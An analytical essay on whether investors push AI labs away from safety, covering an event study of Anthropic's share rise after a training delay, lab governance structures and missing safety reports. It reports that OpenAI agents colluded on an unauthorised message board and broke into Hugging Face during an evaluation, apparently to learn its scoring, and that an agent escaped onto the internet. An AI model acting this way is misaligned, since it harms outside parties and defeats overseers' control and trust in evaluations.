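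Finances could matter a great deal, because a delay costs owners far more when it might derail a funding round the lab depends on. Anthropic has $249 billion in the bank, so its owners can ignore that danger. Without that money, the same people with the same values might choose differently.

Two episodes suggest that labs can show restraint without being rich. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, when it was a small company with no product on sale, but it also had no revenue growth to sustain and far fewer shareholders. OpenAI paused its training in September 2026 while it had a large operating loss and was preparing to go public, but only after one of its agents had escaped onto the internet. There is no known case of Anthropic delaying a model while its growth was poor, its cash was low and nothing had gone wrong.

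The terms Amodei set will soon provide a harder test. In January he has to decide whether the security work is good enough to start pretraining. Shortly afterwards Anthropic will report its 2026 results, which frees the largest batch of locked-up shares for sale. A second delay would come when many of his colleagues were about to sell and investors were looking for renewed growth. Anthropic would still have plenty of cash, so the delay would be weak evidence of how it behaves when money runs short. But it would be the first delay to cost its staff money just as they were selling their shares.

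## Do markets reward safety, punish it or ignore it?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November 2026, the day it announced the delay in training its next model. The rise suggests that investors didn't object to the delay, but several other things could also explain it. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price, though these need more data than a newly listed company has.

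### How an event study works

The researcher first measures how a company's shares normally move with the market, using days well before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which studies companies that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days beforehand. A line fitted through those days gives two numbers. One, b, is how much the shares tend to move when the market moves by 1%, and the other, a, is their average change on a day when the market is flat. If the shares return r on the day of the event and the market returns m, then

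abnormal return = r − (a + b × m).

For example, if a is zero and b is 1.5, a share that rises 5% on a day when the market rises 2% has an abnormal return of 2%. Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors took time to digest it.

Prices react only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Suppose a delay would reduce a lab's value by 4%, and investors already think it 75% likely. The price already reflects three percentage points of the loss, so the shares fall by only about 1% when the delay is announced. Something similar probably happened in October, when Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth became known. Mowshowitz noted that the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by only about 4%, because people already knew it had gone through a rough patch.

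Other news on the same day is harder to deal with. As *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out, an abnormal return around an event doesn't show that the event caused it. Researchers usually average over many events so that unrelated good and bad news roughly cancels out, but that isn't possible with a single announcement.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

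Amodei published his essay about the delay before the market opened, and the shares began the day about 7% higher, according to Nolan. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that the shares closed up about 16% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing. That implies a previous close of about $91.88.

The gain in dollars depends on which shares we count. Anthropic's market value of $1.42 trillion at the close covers only its 13.3 billion existing shares. Including the shares it has promised but not yet issued brings the total to about 18.1 billion, the number used for the "fully diluted" $1.5 trillion valuation in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

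| | Rise per share | Gain on existing shares | Gain including promised shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the open (7%) | $6.43 | $86bn | $116bn |
| At the close (15.86%) | $14.57 | $194bn | $263bn |

The wider market explains little of Anthropic's rise on 30 November. The S&P 500 rose 0.65% that day and the Nasdaq Composite 1.45%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). Anthropic's abnormal return was 14.4% if its shares normally move as much as the Nasdaq, and 13% if they normally move twice as much. It is too early to tell which is closer, because the standard method for estimating this needs months of earlier prices and 30 November was only Anthropic's seventh day of trading.

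The most serious rival explanation for the rise is news about encryption. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. On Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributed the rise mainly to this news. Gains in cybersecurity shares support that explanation. Cloudflare rose 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, and neither had an obvious reason to gain from a delay in training a Claude model.

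The rumours had some basis. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. The market was closed for the weekend, so it had not yet reacted to the confirmed news.

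Anthropic's shares were also already recovering. They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, partly because a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia hurt AI shares. They then gained 11% on Friday 27 November, before anyone knew of the delay (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) gives both days' moves). 정 thought bargain-hunting had contributed to Monday's rise, but reported the view that stronger safety measures had increased trust in the company. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) mentioned both the rise and the delay without saying that one caused the other.

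The opening price is probably the better measure of the response to the essay, since traders had time to read about the delay before the market opened, and the shares gained another 8% afterwards. But the opening price also reflected the weekend's rumours. The delay could even have lowered the price by a few percent while the encryption story raised it by more.

Anthropic's six-week delay was probably a surprise. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Investors may have liked the delay because it implied that Anthropic thought losing six weeks would do it little harm. One of the delay's stated aims was to protect the model's weights from theft. Those weights are among the company's most valuable property, so even a shareholder who cared nothing for the public could approve.

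If investors counted only the cost of the delay, we should have expected Anthropic's value to fall by 1.6%, or about $20 billion. This assumes that the delay pushed back all of the company's future earnings by six weeks and that investors want a return of 15% a year. The estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models, but it would be too low if customers left for good.

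A loss of 1.6% is far too small to detect in a share that had just gained 11% in a day. Researchers usually want an effect of at least twice the typical random error before they rule out chance. If Anthropic's shares typically move by 8% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, researchers would need about 100 similar announcements to detect a 1.6% effect, since averaging 100 events cuts the error from 8% to 0.8%. Even the abnormal return of 14.4% falls slightly short of this standard, at 1.8 times the typical move.

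So the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution, but it counts against the strongest version of the opposite view, that shareholders sell as soon as a lab slows down. Whatever investors thought of the delay, Anthropic's managers saw the company gain almost $200 billion in value on the day they announced it, which should make the next delay easier to propose.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

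Safety failures also test how markets respond, and OpenAI had a large one in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

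OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price. Deals after the break-in show no obvious penalty. In August OpenAI bought back staff shares at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as before the break-in. By November it was raising money at $1.25 trillion, 47% more.

That round still fell well short of what OpenAI had asked for. If investors had cut the price from $1.4 trillion entirely because of the break-in, the incident would have cost OpenAI's shareholders 11%, or $150 billion. But Tangermann connected the shortfall to heavy falls in Google, Amazon and Intel shares, and to doubts about whether an industry with so much debt would ever make a profit. OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing by then.

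Customers didn't leave in any visible numbers either. OpenAI's revenue was still growing fast in September, and people inside the company blamed its later stall on a disappointing model. Most customers had lost nothing in the attack, which hit another company.

The break-in did cost OpenAI money in other ways, as the company paid for new security work and lost research time. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The lawsuit came two weeks after the first reports of the disappointing round, so investors who had already agreed to a price couldn't have allowed for it, though those still deciding could.

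An event study of the break-in might still be possible using SoftBank's shares, because they trade daily in Tokyo and SoftBank's stake in OpenAI makes up a large part of its value. Researchers would have to account for the effect of SoftBank's other holdings on the share price.

In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $100 billion of its value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Investors may have been punishing the error, but they may also have feared that Google was falling behind, because Microsoft had shown off a new AI search engine the day before the fall. In that case, the lesson for Alphabet's managers was to move faster.

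### What published studies measure

Cyberattacks on listed companies are a close parallel to AI incidents, and researchers have many more of them to study. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) collected incidents from newswire headlines and measured the victims' abnormal returns. The overall effect was statistically significant at the 1% level in a simple calculation, but that strong result disappeared once the researchers corrected the standard errors, which contradicts most earlier studies. The exceptions were mainly data breaches and attacks on health companies, which did lower share prices.

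Data breaches harm a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere or sue. If investors treat AI incidents the same way, a leak of customers' documents would worry them more than an agent attacking a stranger's computers. But this is only an analogy, and a security failure at a bank is weak evidence of how investors would react to a model that helped someone build a weapon.

Other studies cover AI, but focus more on its progress than its failures. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted companies by how closely their shares follow news about AI and compared them around major model releases. Shares of the most sensitive companies did better than those of the least sensitive, and the gap was larger around releases, although much of it built up gradually at other times. A release can therefore raise the value of many holdings at once for a fund that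 owns shares in every industry, which weakens the argument that such funds would favour delay.

Some investors lose money when AI improves. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) followed 31 companies around three pieces of AI news in early 2026. Eight sold older technology services, 16 were financial firms that relied heavily on older systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies served as a comparison. Around the second event, on 24 February, trading in both the service companies and the comparison group was about twice its normal level, but only some of that heavy trading came with sharp price falls. Heavy trading is therefore a poor sign of what investors think about the news. Trading in Anthropic's shares on 30 November was 2.3 times that of the previous session, but the previous session was the shortened Friday after Thanksgiving.

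Researchers already have much of the data they would need for a proper study of how investors react to AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gathered 1,901 incidents from three public databases, recorded who had provided or deployed each system, and compared the incidents with the risks those organisations disclose to the US securities regulator. Adding share prices would show whether investors react differently to harm to customers than to harm to outsiders. The hard part would be finding the day investors learned of each incident, which may be months after the harm.

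### Does safety sell?

Labs often present safety as good business, and some buyers agree. For its report *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that owns shares in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who choose technology for American businesses. Among businesses that had recently switched AI models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. Those gaps are too small to mean much, and the survey is two years old. It also combined security with safety, so the 46% could include both buyers worried about leaked contracts and buyers worried about biological weapons.

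They want quite different things from a lab:

| What the lab does | Who suffers if it fails | Would a customer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces errors and unpredictable behaviour | Mostly the customer | Yes |
| Keeps customers' data private | The customer | Yes |
| Refuses dangerous requests | Outsiders | Seldom, and wrongful refusals annoy customers |
| Limits military use and surveillance | Soldiers, civilians, citizens | Some will, and the Pentagon wouldn't |
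| Keeps models from escaping during testing | Outsiders, including other companies | Hardly, since customers can't see it |

Anthropic's weak summer illustrates the difference. Among its problems, Mowshowitz lists customers' concerns about how Anthropic stores data from its Fable model and their dislike of several other models. Customers had also complained about refusals, and Anthropic loosened some safeguards in September. Customers wanted better data handling and fewer refusals for their own benefit, and fewer refusals did not make outsiders safer.

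Some safeguards protect both customers and outsiders. Better control of AI agents, for example, makes them less likely to delete a customer's files or attack a stranger. Markets may therefore pay for a good deal of research that also reduces larger dangers, but they offer little incentive for work that protects only outsiders.

The prospectus indicates what Anthropic thought share buyers wanted to hear. Its cover describes the company's legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its risk factors mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz found existential risk mentioned only briefly, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing had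 little on the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic had expected its willingness to make sacrifices for safety to win over shareholders, it would presumably have given that more space. The law also encourages a focus on risks to investors, because a prospectus exists to warn them.

Public benefit status could lower the share price if investors fear that directors will put the mission ahead of profits. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, so it saw more room for the score to fall than to rise. Buyers don't seem to have been deterred. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 and sold them for $83, 12% above the middle of that range. Nobody knows what shares in an otherwise identical company with an ordinary legal form would have sold for, so the price could still include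 a discount of 5% or 10%.

Safe Superintelligence is a clear example of investors paying for a promise of safety. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two others in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and announced that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders wrote that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. The company reportedly raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in 2025 at $32 billion.

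Safe Superintelligence's investors accepted that they might wait years for any revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always want a launch this quarter. But they may not have been paying for caution. Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund the campaign against strict state AI laws, was among the early backers. Sutskever is one of the most successful researchers in the field, and an investor could bet on his talent while giving little weight to his worries. The company also had no customers, so its promise to hold off on products lost it no sales. And the $3 billion it raised is about a thirtieth of what Anthropic raised in its listing, so investors this patient have never had to finance a frontier lab's computers.

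### How much does safety cost?

Investors might ignore safety spending because it is too small to matter. Labs tend to describe it as headcount or a share of computing power, so its cost in dollars has to be estimated.

Anthropic's staff moves this autumn involve roughly 150 people, about 3% of its workforce. If each costs $2 million a year including shares, which is a guess, together they cost $300 million a year. That is around 0.4% of Anthropic's operating expenses, which are running at about $70 billion a year, so a shareholder could reasonably ignore it.

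Computing power can cost much more. If a quarter of a lab's computing needed monitoring, monitoring it at OpenAI's rate of 20% would add 5% to the computing bill, or $2 billion a year for a lab that spends $40 billion. Investors would notice the lower profit margin, though the cost is still small compared with the growth they are paying for.

A six-week delay could cost Anthropic's shareholders $20 billion, on the pessimistic assumption that it postpones all earnings. That is more than 60 times the yearly cost of those 150 people. Investors can therefore sincerely support a large safety team and still object when it wants to hold back a launch.

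## Can a lab's legal form hold investors off?

How much an investor's objection to a delay matters depends on what shareholders can do to directors who ignore it. Shareholders can usually sell their shares, vote for other directors or sue. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted legal forms that limit shareholders' voting power and give them few grounds to sue.

### What directors owe shareholders

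US law doesn't require a company to maximize profit in every decision. Directors owe shareholders care and loyalty, but courts follow the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Suppose the board of an ordinary company postpones an AI model's release for three months because it fears an accident. To win a suit over $5 billion in lost sales, a shareholder would have to show that the directors hadn't informed themselves properly or that they stood to gain personally.

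Many boards believe otherwise, and the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think this mistake is one reason listed companies lose their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies their theory to AI labs. Hart and Zingales also blame takeovers. A bidder might offer shareholders a high price because it plans to cut safety spending. Someone with a few hundred shares knows their choice won't decide the outcome, so they take the money even if they would rather the company stayed careful. Directors who see this coming may cut the spending themselves to keep the share price up and the bidder away.

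The legal duty to shareholders also has real force when a buyer offers enough. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quoted the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, they would have breached their duties by refusing.

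Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse investors. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires them to balance profit against the public purpose, so they can reject a bid or postpone a launch for the public's sake without having to justify the decision as good business. Courts apply the business judgment rule to this balancing too, so a board that considers everyone's interests and sides with the public is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it.

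But a board that considers everyone's interests and sides with shareholders faces just as little legal risk. Only shareholders can sue directors for striking the wrong balance, so people whom an accident might hurt can't. Very little public litigation has addressed whether directors honoured a company's stated purpose. Scholars cited in *Amoral Drift* doubt that this legal form can hold directors to account if they abandon the public, and some consider it nearly redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have much of the same freedom. Being a public benefit corporation therefore allows a lab to be cautious but doesn't require it, so much depends on who chooses the directors.

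### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
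| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few specified matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says it designed the trust to make directors properly balance profit and the public benefit when the consequences would reach far beyond the company. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard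 physicist.

The trust's right to appoint a majority of the board has not always given it one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, before the listing. The trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. If the directors tied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote.

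The co-founders jointly hold a single share that elects the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Selling new shares can't dilute its 50.1% of the vote, and each co-founder would keep a say over it even after giving away 98% of their own stock. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Seven founders can tie only if someone abstains, but six could split three to three. The share disappears once there have been fewer than three founders still working at the company for 90 days.

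Outside shareholders wouldn't gain control of Anthropic even then, because the trust would still choose most directors. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Such terms make a board slow to replace, which is why companies once used them against hostile takeovers. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to give its president, Daniela Amodei, a seat on it.

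Employees who hold Class E shares are another group of insiders with some say. Rijo found in the filed contracts that employees lose these shares if they go to work for a competitor. Two charities have also given Dario Amodei the irrevocable right to vote their Anthropic shares.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped set up the trust, describes its original design. A "failsafe" let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinises AI companies, objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

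Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors can no longer overrule the trust alone, which helps a lab that wants to ignore their expectations. But this would do little to address concerns about the shares that founders and employees hold themselves.

Anthropic has also made it hard for outsiders to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit. The founders' special share doesn't count towards the total, and Amazon and Google's non-voting 28% presumably doesn't either, which leaves at most about 9.6 billion of the 13.3 billion existing shares. A group could therefore need up to 960 million shares,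 worth $80 billion at the offer price and equal to about 85% of the shares sold in the listing. Someone who first bought in the listing couldn't qualify before November 2027.

The trustees, Anthropic itself and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. *Amoral Drift* had already pointed out that shareholders might sue trustees whose caution reduced profits, but are unlikely to sue trustees who let a dangerous and profitable product through.

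### Who decides on a release

According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies how the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to release the model, delay it, restrict access or withhold it. A board committee helps oversee this work. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

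Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk report and the resulting plans are adequate. A report needs approval from both the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create most of the danger.

The trust gets a direct say when Anthropic justifies proceeding by pointing to its competitors, but not when Anthropic concludes that its own model is safe enough. If managers eager to meet a quarterly revenue target judged the risk to be low, they wouldn't need the trustees' approval. Somebody also has to decide whether a report "relies heavily" on the argument about rivals. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

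### What Anthropic warned its investors about

Anthropic spent about 94 pages of its prospectus on risks. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", according to Nolan. It said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". It also said that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. In that case, in Shavell's terms, some victims might never collect what the company owed them.

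These warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor who read that the company might delay or withhold a model can hardly claim later that nobody mentioned it. Anthropic also told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Shareholders therefore have fair notice that the directors may choose caution, but the same notice would cover a decision to press ahead despite the dangers.

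### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025. Since then, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the sole right to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation, and it can also remove them. The Foundation holds these powers through its Class N shares. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they have no votes.

OpenAI accepted stricter safety rules than those that govern Anthropic. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests, which Anthropic's directors must weigh. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract gives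 the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters.

The Delaware Department of Justice required at least two of the OpenAI foundation's directors to stay off the corporation's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). One of them is the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee and can still attend all the corporation's board meetings and see everything its directors see. The other foundation directors can serve on both boards, and a director who has approved the corporation's revenue plan might be reluctant to upset it when acting for the foundation.

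OpenAI must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its own power to appoint directors. Managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. But the rule applies only to decisions that someone has classified as safety questions. If managers treat a launch date as a commercial matter, directors may give revenue as much weight as they like.

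### Do these bodies have any real power?

Critics doubt that OpenAI's foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Its directors did dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but staff and Microsoft got the decision reversed within days. OpenAI presented its two pauses in 2026 as the company's own decisions, so they don't show that the committee would overrule reluctant managers.

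Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. None of the four trustees has made a career of AI safety. They might notice a financial scandal or a threat to national security well before a subtle flaw in a safety test, and would depend on Anthropic's managers to explain the flaw.

A deeper criticism is that both structures guard against the wrong people, because staff and suppliers can push a lab towards profit without having votes. *Amoral Drift* made this argument about OpenAI's 2023 crisis. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic relies on companies like them for the chips and data centres it needs to run Claude. Staff can leave, and many own shares worth millions.

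Anthropic's co-founders are large shareholders too, each with about 240 million ordinary shares worth $20 billion at the offer price. If a 90-day delay pushed back all of the company's earnings, and investors wanted a 15% annual return, the shares would lose about 3.4% of their value. Each founder would lose roughly $680 million on paper, including $135 million from the fifth they plan to keep. People that rich can probably bear such a loss more easily than a fund manager whose job depends on this year's return. But they still have a financial interest in speed, and a founder who believes that Anthropic must lead the field to do good has another reason to want it.

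Defenders of founder control can accept all of this and still argue that founder control makes a delay much easier. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic meant the extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Someone who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes and couldn't choose most of the board. The takeover threat that Hart and Zingales describe therefore has little force at Anthropic. When Amodei postponed training eleven days after the listing, shareholders who disliked it could only sell their shares.

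Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Among technology companies listed since 1980, those with multiple classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that a lab can keep control from its shareholders and still find buyers for its shares. It doesn't show that founder control improves a company, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

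Founder control protects whatever the founders decide, including an early launch. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Gadinis, a Berkeley Law professor, argued in 2026 that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

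### Ninety days late

Sharma proposes a practical test of a board's power to delay a launch. Before launching, the board should ask the finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, that power is of little use.

Both labs could afford a delay. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for another three months, instead of growing by 47% again, it would lose about $8 billion in sales, equal to 3% of its cash. OpenAI has enough cash for nearly three years, but a delay would be more awkward for it because it is still looking for investors.

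Suppose, then, that a lab's safety staff want 90 more days to test a model and its sales staff want to launch. The two companies would settle the dispute differently:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order the delay? | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board | Managers, the corporation's board or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who could overrule it? | The board, if managers ordered the delay | The foundation's board, which could change the committee's powers after notifying California |
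| Who could sue to end it? | Shareholders, with poor prospects | Shareholders, with even poorer prospects, because directors can't weigh profit in safety decisions |
| Who could sue if the lab launched anyway? | Shareholders; for a breach of the trust agreement, also the trustees and the founders' company | Shareholders; for a breach of OpenAI's undertakings, also state attorneys general |

If Amodei wanted to launch a model and Anthropic's safety staff opposed it, the trustees couldn't order a delay. They could press the directors to intervene and eventually replace the directors they had appointed, but the model might be on sale by then. At OpenAI, Kolter's committee could halt the same launch even if Altman objected. OpenAI therefore has the stronger check on paper. Anthropic relies more on its founders' judgement, and they have recently been willing to delay a model when nothing had gone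 wrong.

OpenAI also answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity". Either official could go to court if OpenAI ignored its safety committee, but neither could stop a launch merely because they thought it unwise. Anthropic has made no comparable commitments to a public official.

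Investors may press OpenAI to loosen its undertakings. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure hindered a listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. California's attorney general could refuse, so investors who wanted to weaken the safety committee would first have to persuade an elected official.

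## Are investors the cause, or would rivalry alone produce the same conduct?

Shielding a lab from its shareholders won't do much for safety if the lab would have hurried anyway. Several labs have trained models without selling shares to outsiders, because a profitable parent company or a rich founder paid for the computers. If those labs treat safety no better than OpenAI and Anthropic do, rivalry or the beliefs of a lab's leaders probably explain labs' conduct better than pressure from investors does.

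### Who pays for the other labs

Advertising profits from their parent companies fund Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab. Shareholders in both parents can sell if they dislike a decision, but the founders hold most of the votes, and neither lab has to persuade new investors before training its next model.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab and the maker of the Grok chatbot, depended on outside money until this year. It lost $6.36 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). xAI now belongs to a company with public shareholders, but they have little say, because Musk holds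 82.4% of the votes, according to the Wikipedia article *Initial public offering of SpaceX*.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, comes closest to a lab without investors. High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, funded it entirely until June 2026. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Ordinary investors got no votes and must hold their stakes for five years, a rule meant to discourage quick profits, according to 杨 (2026, *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*). Only a state AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan, can vote.

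DeepSeek didn't stay that cautious about investors for long. Six weeks later it was seeking a valuation of $71 billion, up from about $50 billion (Dina, *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*, 2026). In October it raised another $15 billion and was preparing to list in Shanghai early the following year, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

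杨 reports that DeepSeek needed investors' money because computing had become more expensive and rivals were competing harder for staff. So at DeepSeek rivalry came first and brought the investors in, whereas critics of investors usually assume that investors create the rivalry.

### Missing safety reports

Labs usually publish a system card with each major model, a report on how they tested it and what dangers they found. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits.

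Some weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published a short safety report that an AI governance expert called "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). A longer one followed in late June. Google told Fortune (2025) that its models go through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. If so, Google delayed telling the public about its tests, which is less serious than skipping them.

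Transformer pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards with their models. So on this occasion Google, with a rich parent company, did worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended on repeated funding rounds. Google had no funding round to rush for, but it had spent two years trying to catch up with OpenAI, whose new image feature for ChatGPT took most of the attention that week. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier.

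Google also slowed down when it thought a model was more dangerous. In May 2025 it announced Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for Gemini, and wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations".

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 with no system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, complained that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models before release and reported the results, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Marks works for a competitor, but xAI had not yet published anything that could settle the matter.

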